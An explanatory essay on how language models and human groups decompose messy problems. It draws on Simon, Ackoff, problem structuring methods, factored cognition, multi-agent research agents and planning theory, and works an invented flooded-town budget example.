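# Can language models break down messy problems without losing what matters?

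## What it means to break down a messy problem

Decomposition means splitting a problem into subproblems, working on each separately and then combining the answers. People usually handle problems too big for one person this way. An architect, a structural engineer and a plumber, for example, each work on part of a house. Developers now use language models to decompose problems too. A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to write replies to the text it receives. When asked how a city should prepare for hotter summers, a model can write a list of smaller questions, pass each one to another copy of itself and combine the replies into a single report.

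A cross-cutting concern is a requirement, constraint or consideration that affects several subproblems at once, such as a shared budget, the effect of one measure on another, or the interests of a group that no subquestion mentions. Because it belongs to no single subproblem, no worker is responsible for it, and it can be lost even if no worker makes a mistake. How likely this is depends a good deal on the kind of problem.

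### Problems with a clear structure and problems without one

Three people can calculate 23 × 47 without talking to each other. One works out 20 × 47 = 940, another works out 3 × 47 = 141, and the third adds the two results to get 1,081. The distributive law, (a + b) × c = a × c + b × c, guarantees that the parts add up to the whole, and anyone can check the result.

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, tried to specify what makes a problem easy to hand over. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists six requirements for a well-structured problem. There must be a definite test for any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. The solver must be able to represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between. It must also be able to represent the moves from one state to another. Whatever the solver can learn about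 the problem must fit into that representation. If the problem involves acting on the world, the representation must correctly predict how the world will respond. All of this must take only a feasible amount of computation and search.

Finding a proof in formal logic is close to a well structured problem, if a mechanical proof checker is available. Simon had reservations even about this case, because a person looking for a proof may borrow an analogy from another theorem that nobody had included in the representation of the problem. Designing a house is much less well structured. The client specifies a number of rooms and a budget, but there is no definite test of a good house and no complete list of the materials or shapes the architect might consider. Simon concluded that the boundary between well structured and ill structured problems is vague, and that most problems start out ill structured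 and become well structured only as someone prepares them for a solver.

In 1973, the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber used the term "wicked problems" for public policy problems that have no definitive formulation. People who disagree about what the problem is will also disagree about what would solve it, so there is no final test of a solution and no clear point at which the work is finished.

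Russell Ackoff came to a similar idea from operations research, which applies mathematical and other systematic methods to decisions in organisations. He called a system of interacting problems a "mess". His main example, according to Ramage and Shipp's *Russell Ackoff* (2020), was city life, where health, crime, education, transport and racial tension all affect one another. Ramage and Shipp consider the concept very close to that of a wicked problem. Ackoff wrote in *The Future of Operational Research is Past* (1979, reproduced on the quotation site WIST, 2015) that a mess taken apart "loses its essential properties and so does each of its parts". On this view, it is better to solve the whole mess partially than to solve each of its parts completely.

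In all three accounts, a messy problem is one whose goals, boundaries and parts are unclear or disputed. Ackoff thought breaking up a mess could make it worse, but Simon thought no new kind of problem solving was necessary. Simon's architect divides a house into floor plan and structure, the structure into support, roofing, sheathing and utilities, and the utilities into plumbing, heating and wiring. Each piece soon becomes a manageable task. The heating engineer, for example, knows what indoor temperature to maintain and the coldest weather to expect. Design is then well structured "in the small", within each task, but still ill structured "in the large", across the whole house.

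Ackoff's claim is easier to defend if it means that the links between the parts of a problem need as much attention as the parts do. Taken literally, it would rule out most organised work, since every large organisation divides its labour. Simon would probably not have objected to the weaker reading, since he warned that designers who work piece by piece are likely to neglect the links between the pieces.

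### What a language model does when it decomposes

A language model decomposes a problem in three steps, which it carries out itself or directs other models to carry out. First, it writes subquestions, each with a brief that describes the subproblem and the constraints a worker must respect. Workers, usually further instances of a model, then answer the subquestions. Finally, recomposition combines their answers into an answer to the whole problem. The work passes between these steps in limited messages, called handoffs, so a worker has only the information about the rest of the problem that is in its brief or that it can find itself.

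Research agents work in this way. They are language-model systems that plan an inquiry, search for material and write a report, often by delegating parts to other model instances. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes one that the AI company built around its Claude models in 2025. A lead agent analyses the user's query, saves a plan and creates subagents, giving each an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and limits on its task. The subagents search in parallel, each with its own working memory, and send back condensed findings. The lead agent either writes the answer or orders more searches. In the version Anthropic described, the subagents could not coordinate with one another, and the lead agent could not steer them once they had started.

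On Anthropic's internal test, a team of this kind outperformed a single agent by 90.2 per cent. One query asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. This is nearly as easy to split as multiplication, because each company is a separate lookup and the combined answer is a list. The team also processes far more text than a single agent. Anthropic attributed the success of such systems mainly to this extra processing, so the figure does not isolate the benefit of splitting. The company also warned that the design is a poor fit for tasks with many dependencies between agents, which messy problems have.

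The other use of decomposition is in supervising AI. Factored cognition is the idea that many workers can do hard thinking together by dividing it into many small tasks, with each worker seeing little of the whole. The non-profit Ought described how this could work in a 2018 talk. One person receives a question in a "workspace" and can answer it, make notes or ask subquestions. Each subquestion goes to a different person in a fresh workspace, who can do the same. The result is a tree of questions, in which each answer goes back to the person who asked. A worker might have 15 minutes and sees only their own question and the answers to their subquestions, though a question may contain a pointer to something large, such as a whole book. Ought planned to record what people did in these workspaces and train machines to imitate it.

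Decomposition is attractive because it can let a supervisor see how a system reasons. If developers train a system on its final results alone, its reasoning remains hidden. If the system instead works through small steps of a kind that people endorse, any bad outcome has to result from a series of endorsed steps. Ought called this "far from a guarantee" of good behaviour but a much better starting point. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) still describes decomposition as a core strategy for scalable oversight, the attempt to let less capable people supervise more capable AI.

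*Factored Cognition*, from Ought, includes in its definition the condition that the small tasks be "mostly independent", and the whole approach depends on it. In 2018 it was an open question whether enough hard thinking could be divided that way. The tree of workspaces can in principle carry out any algorithm, so any limit would come from whether workers with 15 minutes each can find the right one. Ought's example of a hard case was a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook, which a reader normally solves with concepts built up over weeks.

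The question remains open. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists it among the unsolved problems of oversight. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives two reasons for doubt when the task is research without a clear standard of success: the subtasks still call for judgement, and existing methods cannot recombine subtasks whose answers are uncertain and correlated. Correlation affects how likely the combined answer is to be right. Suppose an argument has five steps and a checker is 90 per cent sure of each. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five steps are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. If the steps are all right or wrong together because they depend on one shared assumption, the chance is 90 per cent. The checker's five scores are the same in both cases. The shared assumption is a cross-cutting concern, and somebody who checks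 one step at a time cannot see that it is shared.

### Four ways to lose something

A concern can be lost at several points in this process, and a check that catches a loss at one point will miss a loss at another.

An aspect that matters may never get onto the list of parts. Simon observed that some criteria that ought to guide a design "simply remain dormant" because nothing in the course of the work brings them to mind. Such omissions lower a decomposition's coverage, which is the share of the problem's relevant aspects that appear somewhere in it. Measuring coverage requires a fuller list for comparison, and for a messy problem people may dispute that list too.

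A planner can also list a concern but leave it out of the briefs, so that the concern never reaches the workers even if the plan's coverage is perfect. Briefs are easy to get wrong even on simpler matters. Early versions of Anthropic's lead agent gave subagents instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", without specifying how to divide the work. One subagent then researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

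A failure is harder to catch when each part meets the concern but the combined result does not. A roof, a kitchen and a heating system can each be reasonably priced and together cost more than the client has. Ackoff liked to say that a Rolls-Royce engine could make a Hyundai inoperable. The order of the work can cause the same problem, since a later decision may undo something an earlier one secured, perhaps without the designer noticing. Simon quotes an account of how the British Admiralty designed a battleship, with some fourteen departments involved in settling the final details. It generally became apparent only when the drawings were nearly complete that the departments' requirements overlapped and could not all be met within the limits. Round-table conferences then settled the compromises. A recomposition step that merely joins the workers' answers together does not resolve such conflicts.

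Finally, somebody may have framed the problem wrongly before splitting it. Wray, Kirk and Laird (2024), in *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models*, quote the AI pioneer Allen Newell's 1969 suspicion that choosing how to represent a problem "might constitute a substantial part of problem solving". They had language models do that part, turning a plain description into a formal one that a separate program could search. Their test cases were variations on the water-jug puzzle, in which the solver must measure out a given amount of water with two unmarked jugs. The goal of that puzzle is settled, but people often disagree about the goal of a messy problem. A careful decomposition of the wrong question, which Ackoff called doing "the wrong thing righter", can pass every check on its parts.

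If a concern is missing from the final report, a reader often cannot tell from the report alone whether the planner never listed it or it dropped out of the briefs, since both leave the same gap. To tell which happened, the reader needs the list and the briefs too.

### An invented example: the flooded town

Suppose a town has 40 million pounds to deal with flooding. The council splits the work into flood defences, housing and road access, and gives each to a separate team, with all three drawing on the same 40 million. The residents of the flooded district want to stay there. Whether they can depends on all three teams' decisions, but no team is responsible for it.

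### What each kind of evidence can show

Several fields study these losses, but no single method covers all four. Operations researchers have developed problem structuring methods, mostly diagrams and guided discussion, to help people agree on what a messy problem is before anyone tries to solve it. Reports on projects that used these methods are most relevant to framing. They can show what a group noticed during a project, but they can't compare it with the same project run without the method.

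Theoretical work on planning and design, and more recent formal models of dividing tasks among language models, can establish how much is lost by solving the parts of a problem separately if those parts interact in a certain way. Finding out how often real problems meet that condition requires observation.

Tests that ask people or models to list a problem's parts can reveal only what the list omits. To study later stages, researchers have to control what each worker sees. Ought did this with human participants. Such a design can isolate the effect of missing context, though a language model may not fail where a person does. The most direct comparison is to give a model the same task both whole and in parts. However, researchers usually want tasks with known right answers so they can score the results, and those tasks tend to be well structured.

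Studies of research agents at work can follow a system through the kind of open-ended question people actually ask. With access to the system's plans and briefs, they can often locate the step at which something was lost. But they cannot show by themselves that splitting the question caused the loss, since a single agent given the whole question might have missed the same thing.

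## Practice in operations research: structuring a problem before solving it

Operations research began in Britain during the Second World War, when the armed forces needed help using early radar. It later spread to industry. Petropoulos, Laporte and colleagues (2023), in *Operational Research*, judge that airlines, railways and online retailers could not operate at their current scale without it. They attribute part of this success to the network structure of such problems, which suits mathematical treatment. An airline that wants to cover its timetable with as few aircraft as possible also starts with a clear objective.

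Many clients do not know what problem they want solved. In 1997 the health authority for Salford and Trafford, in Manchester, wanted more integrated services for children, and a later project set out to write a "service specification". Nobody had agreed what a service specification was or which services it should cover, and the agencies disagreed about the direction those services should take. The case appears in INFORMS's *Taming Hard Problems with Soft O.R* (2009), in which an advocate of problem structuring methods recommends them to American operations researchers. The article also describes the Cooum, a polluted river in Chennai, India, for which several government agencies share responsibility. Most attempts to improve it were piecemeal engineering projects that worked locally for a time but failed in the long run.

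Optimisation needs an objective, and in cases like these the objective is part of the dispute. Rosenhead (1996), in *What's the Problem?*, complained that the traditional techniques offer "remarkably little assistance in deciding what the problem is". Problem structuring methods, most of which date from the 1960s and 1970s, are meant to help with this. In Rosenhead's account, they lead either to a well-defined project that can be handled with traditional methods, or to a clearer view of the situation that lets the people responsible agree on what to do.

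### Soft systems methodology

Peter Checkland became professor of systems at Lancaster University in 1969 and spent the next decade developing soft systems methodology through projects in industry. He started from systems engineering, which works well when everyone knows what a system is for, but managers often disagreed about that.

The analyst first learns about the history, culture and politics of the situation and draws a "rich picture", an informal sketch of the people involved, their worries and the connections between them. For the flooded town, the picture might show the three council teams, the residents, the river, the farmers upstream and the shopkeepers who depend on the road.

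The next step is to write a root definition, a short statement of what a purposeful system does, for whom and why. The system need not exist. Each definition expresses one point of view about what would be worth doing, and the analyst normally writes several. In 1975 David Smyth, a researcher in Checkland's department, noticed that root definitions worked best when they included six elements, which form the mnemonic CATWOE. Two definitions for the flooded town show how much a definition depends on the worldview behind it.

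| Element | A system to limit flood damage | A system to keep the residents in their district |
|---|---|---|
| Customers: who gains or loses | Property owners | Residents of the flooded district |
| Actors: who does the work | Council engineers | Council staff, builders and residents |
| Transformation: what changes | Property at high risk becomes property at lower risk | Residents who may have to leave become residents who can safely stay |
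| Worldview: what makes this worthwhile | Flooding is a cost to reduce as cheaply as possible | A community is worth more than its buildings |
| Owner: who could stop it | The council | The council |
| Environmental constraints: what it must accept | 40 million pounds and the shape of the valley | The same, and the time people can spend in temporary housing |

The analyst builds a conceptual model from each root definition, which is a diagram of the activities the system would need and which of them depend on which. In the model for the second definition, somebody must find out which residents want to stay, then work out which combinations of flood defences, housing and road would let them.

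The participants then compare the model with the real situation. For each activity, they ask whether anybody does it now, and how well. In the town, nobody works out which combinations would let the residents stay, because each team makes only one of the three decisions. The comparison turns this cross-cutting concern into a task the council can assign to someone. Finally, the participants debate which changes are both desirable and feasible. Checkland looked for accommodations, meaning changes that people with different worldviews could all live with, rather than a consensus.

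The comparison reveals gaps only relative to the models somebody has built. If the town's analyst had written only the first definition, the engineers' activities might have matched the model quite well. The method encourages several definitions, but it has no rule for telling when the analyst has enough.

### Cognitive mapping

Colin Eden, Fran Ackermann and their colleagues used cognitive maps to capture how each person understands a problem. Their maps are networks of short phrases joined by arrows that mean "may lead to". The technique draws on the psychologist George Kelly's theory that people make sense of the world through contrasts.

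*Getting Started with Cognitive Mapping*, a 1992 tutorial by Ackermann, Eden and Cropper, works through part of an interview. A manager has to decide on offices for the York and Humberside region of England. The organisation could centralise its service in Leeds or open local offices. Local offices might improve the service but would probably raise administration costs, and too much decentralisation might mean clients in different places receive different treatment.

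The mapper cuts this account into phrases of at most about 10 to 12 words, keeping the speaker's own language. If two phrases contrast, such as centralising in Leeds and opening local offices, the mapper treats them as the two ends of one idea. Goals go at the top of the page, broad strategic directions below them and detailed options at the bottom. The mapper then draws arrows from means to ends. For example, an arrow runs from "local representation" up to "improve the level of service".

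No single office can guarantee uniform treatment of clients, so a plan that divided the question by town, with one worker studying Hull and another Sheffield, could easily leave it out. The map shows it as a goal alongside the others, with an arrow to it from the choice that threatens it.

The mapper can also learn from the shape of the finished map. When a speaker returns to an issue, the mapper links each new thought to the phrase already on the page, so the issues with the most links are often the ones that matter most to the speaker. If an idea has no links, the mapper can ask another question about it. Arrows can also form a loop. In the flooded town, a wall might make riverside land seem safe, which encourages people to build there. The new buildings increase the damage if water ever comes over the wall, and this creates pressure for a higher wall. The loop involves the work of both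 the flood defence team and the housing team, so neither would find it by mapping only its own subject.

A facilitator can combine group members' individual maps into one. Leaving the names off helps people judge an idea on its merits instead of the status of whoever proposed it.

Ackermann and colleagues write that "there is no definitive map of an account", since two mappers will interpret the same words differently. They recommend going through the map with the person interviewed, who can correct it. Even then, an arrow on the map shows what that person sincerely believes, which may be wrong. The Open University's *Diagramming for development 2* likewise defines a cognitive map as an indication of the beliefs people hold about a problem.

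### Strategic choice and the flooded town

The strategic choice approach is the closest of these methods to ordinary decomposition because it starts by dividing a problem into separate decisions. John Friend and his colleagues developed it in the 1960s, largely through work with local authorities and town planners. Hobbs (2023), who worked with Friend, describes four modes: shaping the problem, designing possible strategies, comparing them and choosing what to do. A group can move between these modes in any order. *STRAD 2 for Windows* (Friend, 2002), the manual for a program that supports the approach, describes the procedure in enough detail to apply it to the flooded town.

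Shaping begins with decision areas, which are choices that somebody has to make. The town's three areas are flood defences, housing and the road. The group links two areas if considering them together might lead to a different outcome from considering them separately. When there are too many areas to study at once, the group selects a smaller focus. The program can suggest one by giving points for importance, urgency and links, including links to areas outside the current graph, but users can overrule it. The town has only three areas, all drawing on one budget, so it can keep them all.

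Designing means listing the options in each area and finding out which can go together. The council can build a wall for 22 million pounds or store floodwater upstream for 14 million. It can rebuild the damaged homes in place for 16 million or relocate the residents for 10 million. It can raise the existing road for 10 million or reroute it for 5 million.

Upstream storage and the new road are incompatible because the road would cross land that the storage would flood. Friend calls this incompatibility an option bar, and the program lets users record the reason for each bar. Two options in each of three areas give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, or schemes. The bar rules out the two schemes that include both upstream storage and the new road, which leaves six.

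The budget is harder to represent. The most expensive pair of options, the wall and rebuilding, costs only 38 million, so no pair exceeds the budget, but three or more costs together can. The program's compatibility grid lets users rule out only pairs of options. They have to exclude combinations that span three or more areas later, when they compare whole schemes.

| Flood defences | Housing | Road | Cost (£ million) | Feasible? | Can residents stay? |
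|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | Rebuild | Raise | 48 | No, over budget | – |
| Wall | Rebuild | Reroute | 43 | No, over budget | – |
| Wall | Relocate | Raise | 42 | No, over budget | – |
| Wall | Relocate | Reroute | 37 | Yes | No |
| Storage | Rebuild | Raise | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| Storage | Rebuild | Reroute | 35 | No, incompatible | – |
| Storage | Relocate | Raise | 34 | Yes | No |
| Storage | Relocate | Reroute | 29 | No, incompatible | – |

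Three schemes are feasible, and only one of them lets the residents stay. It uses the whole budget.

Suppose the three teams work separately. The engineers prefer the wall, the housing team prefers to rebuild, and the road team prefers to raise the road. Each choice is reasonable, but together they cost 48 million, which is 8 million too much.

The council might try to prevent this by giving the flood defence team a fixed share of 20 million and the housing and road teams 10 million each. The flood defence team can no longer afford the wall, so it chooses storage for 14 million. The housing team can't afford to rebuild, so it relocates the residents for 10 million. The road team raises the road for 10 million. The total is 34 million, every team is within its limit and no two options conflict. But the residents have lost their homes in the district, and the flood defence team has 6 million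 left over, which is exactly the extra amount the housing team needed to rebuild.

An auditor checking each team's work would find no error. Shares of 14, 16 and 10 million would have produced the scheme that lets the residents stay, but the council could not have known to set those shares without first comparing whole schemes.

When the group chooses a scheme, it also has to decide what to do about uncertainty. The approach separates uncertainty into three kinds. The first is technical, such as whether upstream storage would hold back a severe flood, and calls for investigation. The second is about values, such as whether keeping the residents in place is worth 6 million more than the cheapest scheme, and calls for a political answer. The third is about other people's decisions, and calls for negotiation, as it would if the upstream land belonged to a neighbouring council. The group ends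 with a "progress package", which records what it will decide now, what it will explore and what it will leave for later.

The group can also go back to a recorded reason and ask what would change if it no longer applied. If storage and rerouting could be combined, the town could rebuild the homes at a total cost of 35 million. So if engineers could carry the new road over the flooded land for less than an extra 5 million, the residents could stay and the council would save money. Nobody would have been prompted to ask about this if the group had recorded only that the two options conflict, without the reason.

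These numbers are invented to make the loss easy to see, and say nothing about how often real councils face one like it.

### What the methods require of a good structure

Each option in the table also rests on assumptions. Richard Mason and Ian Mitroff developed strategic assumption surfacing and testing for problems in which rival strategies depend on conflicting assumptions. The supporters of each strategy state what must be true for it to work. The groups then challenge one another's assumptions, try to agree on a common set and build a new strategy on it. In the flooded town, supporters of the two cheaper schemes would have to defend the assumption that residents will accept 10 million pounds' worth of relocation. If many residents refuse to move, those schemes may not work.

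The Nautilus Institute's *Guidance for solving wicked problems* (2008) presents criteria from Rosenhead under which methods for such problems should accommodate several perspectives, work through repeated group discussion, be transparent and focus on the relationships between distinct alternatives. Together with the procedures above, these criteria imply four tests that can apply to any decomposition, including one that a language model writes.

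The structure should record the links between parts as well as the parts themselves. The list "flood defences, housing, road" covers the town's decisions well, but a worker who receives only the housing brief cannot know that money might be available from another team.

Someone should also compare several framings before settling on one. A planner who goes straight from the request to a list of subquestions has already adopted a worldview, perhaps without noticing. In soft systems methodology, alternative root definitions make that choice visible.

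People affected by a problem should be able to recognise their concerns in the way it is broken down. A resident who reads "housing: rebuild or relocate" may not see that the council will decide under this heading whether the neighbourhood survives. In cognitive mapping, the mapper keeps the speaker's own words and shows them to the speaker, which makes such a mismatch easier to catch.

People need to be able to revise the structure as they learn more. The strategic choice program lets users unlock a choice they have already made, and they can use the reasons they recorded to decide which choices to reconsider. In the 2025 version of Anthropic's research agent, the lead agent could not redirect subagents during a round of work, so a discovery by one subagent could change the plan only after the round ended.

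A decomposition can pass all four tests and still omit something. If the council never invites the upstream farmers to its meetings, everyone present may recognise their own concerns in a structure that ignores the farmers' concerns. The methods help people ask whom they have left out, but cannot guarantee that anyone will ask.

### How good the evidence is

Practitioners have used these methods for decades. Mingers and Rosenhead's *Problem structuring methods in action* (2004) reviews case studies and surveys of their use, and the third edition of *Planning under Pressure*, the main textbook on strategic choice, added short contributions from 21 users. Such reports are good evidence that people can apply the methods to real problems and find them worth the effort. They are weaker evidence that the methods reveal concerns people would otherwise miss, because the same people might have noticed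 those concerns in an ordinary meeting with a competent chair.

Surveys of users have a similar weakness. The INFORMS article cites one answered by more than 90 users of soft systems methodology. Of these, 66 per cent had used it more than once, and 63 per cent rated their success with it as good or very good. A comparable survey in Australia had similar results. But the respondents were judging their own work, and people who had tried the method and given it up had less reason to reply.

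Midgley, Cavana and colleagues (2013), in *Towards a new framework for evaluating systemic problem structuring methods*, found that most claims for these and other participatory methods rested on single cases, often on the researcher's personal reflections alone. Very few studies compared methods, or compared projects run by different people. The largest comparison they discuss, by Thomas Beierle and Jerry Cayford in 2002, covered 239 cases of public participation and found that intensive processes such as mediation workshops achieved a wide range of outcomes better than public meetings did. Midgley and colleagues took this as grounds for cautious optimism, because problem structuring is also fairly intensive, but they did not call it strong evidence, because Beierle and Cayford had no separate category for problem structuring.

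Researchers avoid controlled experiments for several reasons. In a laboratory, a decision has no lasting consequences for the participants, so they may not argue as they would about their own homes. In the field, two situations are rarely similar enough to compare, and some researchers think it unethical to use a community with a real problem as a control group. Many defenders of the methods go further and argue that a method's value lies in whether it helped the people who took part with their particular situation, and that those people are the best judges of whether it did.

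Midgley and colleagues accept much of this argument and reject the idea of universal knowledge about which methods work. Their framework asks evaluators to relate four things: the context, including conflicts and excluded groups; the purposes of those involved, including hidden ones; the method, both on paper and in practice; and the outcomes. The evaluation includes the facilitator's identity, aims and skills, because a gifted facilitator can get good results from a poor method.

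They also wrote a questionnaire for participants to complete straight after a workshop. It has 14 standard questions about what the workshop achieved, 13 about what may have gone wrong, and open questions that evaluators can adapt. They wanted it to serve each local project while collecting data to compare methods. By 2013 they had established that people could and would fill it in, but they had not yet tested whether it measures what it should or gives consistent results. It cannot capture long-term outcomes. They based the questions on six methods, including soft systems methodology and assumption testing but not cognitive mapping or strategic choice.

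The plan for comparing methods assumes that differences between projects will even out as cases accumulate. They won't if facilitators match methods to situations, as good facilitators do. If one method tends to be used for the angriest disputes, for example, more cases will not make the comparison fair.

The defenders are right that participants are the best judges of whether a process was useful to them, but participants cannot know whether they would have found the same concerns by other means. Midgley and colleagues consider laboratory experiments valid for some technical questions, such as whether a computer captures more of a group's statements than a flip chart. Counting how many links between subproblems a group records, with and without a method, seems closer to that sort of question than to the resolution of a bitter conflict. Such an experiment would not test most of the defenders'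 claims, but it would test the one most important for decomposition, that the method reveals concerns a group would otherwise miss.

### What a model could take over

Software took over part of this work long ago. Friend wrote in the manual that the strategic choice program worked best with two to five people around one computer, but could act as a "surrogate facilitator" for a single user. The user supplied the decision areas, links, options and bars, and the program listed the schemes that the bars did not rule out.

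A language model could plausibly do more of the user's share of the work. It can suggest decision areas, propose links with reasons, draft rival root definitions, turn an interview transcript into a cognitive map and argue against an assumption. These tasks mostly require general knowledge and fluent writing, but only experiments can show whether a model proposes the right links.

Ackermann and colleagues note that mappers often recognise a goal in an interview from the speaker's intonation and body language, because people become emphatic about things they regard as good in themselves. Even experienced mappers find goals harder to identify in text, which is all a model has when it receives only a written request.

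*The First Step of Decision Making* (She, Lu and colleagues, 2026) offers a more exact way to separate what a model can work out from what it has to ask. It covers requests for mathematical optimisation in which the user has left something out or got it wrong. For instance, a production planner might report normal working capacity but forget scheduled overtime. A program could then solve the stated problem correctly and still recommend outsourcing work that the factory could have done itself.

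An error in a user's description is recoverable if every version of the problem consistent with that description implies the same correction. A model that reads a budget of "approximately 80" can tell that the figure may be wrong, but not that the true figure is 100. It can correct the error by itself if another sentence gives the exact total, and otherwise has to ask. In an exploratory test, She and colleagues gave GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, one, two or three flawed descriptions of the same problem. It solved substantially fewer problems correctly when it had fewer descriptions to compare.

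The same reasoning applies to the flooded town. Suppose the council asks only for a way to deal with the flooding for no more than 40 million pounds. This could mean spending as little as possible, which leads to the 34 million pound scheme, or letting the residents stay if the budget allows, which leads to the 40 million pound one. Even a skilled reader couldn't tell from the request which the council wants, so a good model would ask.

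Asking questions works best when somebody already has the answer. In the tests that She and colleagues built, an intended problem always exists, and simulated users reply from prepared records that may be complete, outdated or contradictory. The researchers distinguish this from problem structuring, in which people develop a shared definition that nobody had at the start. The residents may not know whether they would accept relocation until they hear what it involves and talk to their neighbours.

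A model could imitate that conversation by playing the residents, the engineers and the farmers upstream, and the exercise might well bring up a concern the council had missed. But it would not commit the real residents to moving or the neighbouring council to releasing the land for storage. The INFORMS article recommends that participants do much of the work in soft systems methodology themselves, because they have the detailed knowledge and because they must eventually commit themselves to acting.

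## Planning and design theory: when parts can be solved separately

People who use problem structuring methods work out by discussion which parts of a problem depend on one another. Planning and design theorists mostly assume that somebody has already written these dependencies down, and ask whether workers can solve the parts separately.

### Strong links within groups, weak links between them

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, imagined a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms let a little through, and the thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles let heat through easily. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperatures within each room even out in hours, but differences between rooms take days to even out.

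Suppose a building has two rooms, each with two equal cubicles. The cubicles in room A start at 10 and 20 degrees, and those in room B at 24 and 30. After a few hours, room A is close to 15 degrees and room B close to 27. After several days, the whole building is close to 21. Anyone forecasting the first few hours in room A can ignore room B, and anyone forecasting the following days needs only one thermometer per room.

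Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. Each group behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run it depends on them only in aggregate, here through their average temperature.

The table below gives invented rates of heat flow between the four cubicles, and also for a ventilation duct that someone might add later.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | Duct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
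| A1 | – | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| A2 | 100 | – | 1 | 0 | 50 |
| B1 | 0 | 1 | – | 100 | 50 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 100 | – | 50 |
| Duct | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | – |

Without the duct, the only link between the rooms is the 1 between A2 and B1, so a worker studying room A loses almost nothing by not knowing about room B.

The duct changes this because it is linked to all four cubicles. If it is grouped with room A, its links to B1 and B2 cross the boundary. If it is grouped with room B, its links to A1 and A2 do. If it forms its own group, all four links cross. Moving single cubicles between groups doesn't help either, because any cubicle outside the duct's group still has a link to it. The only grouping without a crossing link puts the duct and all the cubicles together, which leaves the problem undivided.

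Simon considered an economy nearly decomposable because the price and output of most goods depend mainly on a few other goods. But consumers buy from most industries at once, so he had to modify the idea "slightly" to account for consumption.

He also explained why people tend to lose links of this kind when they write an outline. An outline has a place for relations among the main parts and within each part, but not for a detailed link between a piece of one part and a piece of another. A list of subquestions is also an outline, so a planner who writes one has to record such links elsewhere.

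Simon thought that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but that many natural ones are, because complex things form much faster from stable parts. In his example, two watchmakers make watches with 1,000 parts each. One has to start the watch again whenever the phone rings. The other builds stable units of ten parts, so he loses only the unit he is working on. If the chance of an interruption is one in 100 as each part is added, the first watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch.

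Simon admitted that nearly decomposable systems might also seem common because people fail to notice or understand the other kind. If that is even partly true, experience with well-understood systems is a poor guide to how well a messy problem will split into parts.

A weak link between subsystems can also have a large effect. A small heat leak changes the temperature only a little, but that extra warmth might set off a sprinkler. The essay *Simon on complexity* (2013) treats such non-linearity as a difficulty for Simon's 1962 view, because it casts doubt on whether anyone can disentangle the influences of connected subsystems.

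### The Sussman anomaly

Even a problem with three toy blocks can be hard to split into parts that can be solved separately. Blocks A and B are on a table, and block C is on A. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. A planner may move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. *Planning for Conjunctive Goals* (Chapman, 1985) uses this problem, called the Sussman anomaly, as the classic example of subgoals that interfere with each other.

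The obvious decomposition has two subgoals, "A on B" and "B on C". The table compares a planner that finishes one subgoal before starting the other with a planner that considers both throughout.

| Move | "A on B" first | "B on C" first | Both in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C to the table | B onto C (subgoal achieved) | C to the table |
| 2 | A onto B (subgoal achieved) | B to the table (subgoal undone) | B onto C |
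| 3 | A to the table (subgoal undone) | C to the table | A onto B |
| 4 | B onto C | B onto C | |
| 5 | A onto B | A onto B | |

A planner that starts with "A on B" has to take A off again to move B. If it starts with "B on C", A is trapped at the bottom of the pile. Both routes take five moves, while the best plan takes three.

In *CS 540 Lecture Notes*, Dyer points out that the best plan interleaves the two subgoals. Its first and last moves serve "A on B", and the move between them serves "B on C". A worker told only to put B on C has no reason to move C first, since B can go straight onto it. Doing that would complete the worker's task but make the rest of the job harder.

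Someone who sees the whole plan can sometimes repair it afterwards. In the "A on B" first column, moves 2 and 3 cancel out, and *Blocks World* shows that deleting such wasted steps leaves the efficient plan. This repair is easy with blocks on paper, but it would be expensive if the first team had already poured concrete.

*Macro-Operators* (Korf, 1985) gives the general condition that the two subgoals fail to meet, called serializability. A set of subgoals is serializable if the solver can achieve them in some order without violating any it has already achieved. Serializability does not guarantee that the solver knows the right order, or that any single subgoal is easy.

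Korf blamed the anomaly on the choice of subgoals. If the planner adds "C on the table" as a subgoal and achieves it first, each of the three subgoals takes one move and none has to be undone. So when a decomposition fails, the problem may still split well in another way.

Rubik's Cube is a harder case because every published solution that Korf knew of disturbed pieces already in place in order to position the rest. He used a computer to calculate how far each of the 3,674,160 possible states of a smaller 2×2×2 cube was from the solution. Then he tested four natural measures of progress, such as the number of pieces in the right position. None of them had any positive correlation with the real distance, and states that scored almost as well as a solved cube were further from the solution than average. For a problem like this, the number of finished parts is not a useful measure of how close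 the whole is to being finished.

Rubik's Cube can still be solved one piece at a time. Korf's program learned fixed sequences of moves, each of which disturbs the solved pieces but restores them by the end and puts one more in place.

Planners have good reason to keep trying to achieve goals one at a time. Lipovetzky and Geffner, in *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, proved that many standard test domains are easy to solve if the goal is a single condition, though the usual test problems require several conditions at once.

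Programmers found ways to handle the interference. Gerald Sussman's program HACKER, described in *Progress Report* (1973), marked the subgoals it had achieved as "protected" so that it could catch a later step that would undo one. *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans* (Sacerdoti, 1975) described a planner that left the order of steps open for as long as possible, to avoid committing to a bad one. Chapman's planner, TWEAK, refined this approach, and he proved that it finds a solution whenever one exists.

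### Filling in an outline

Planners can also divide a problem by level of detail. A traveller might first decide to fly to Lagos and take a train from there, and only later work out how to reach the airport and which ticket to buy. This outline leaves out timetables. If every flight lands after the last train, the traveller has to go back and choose another outline.

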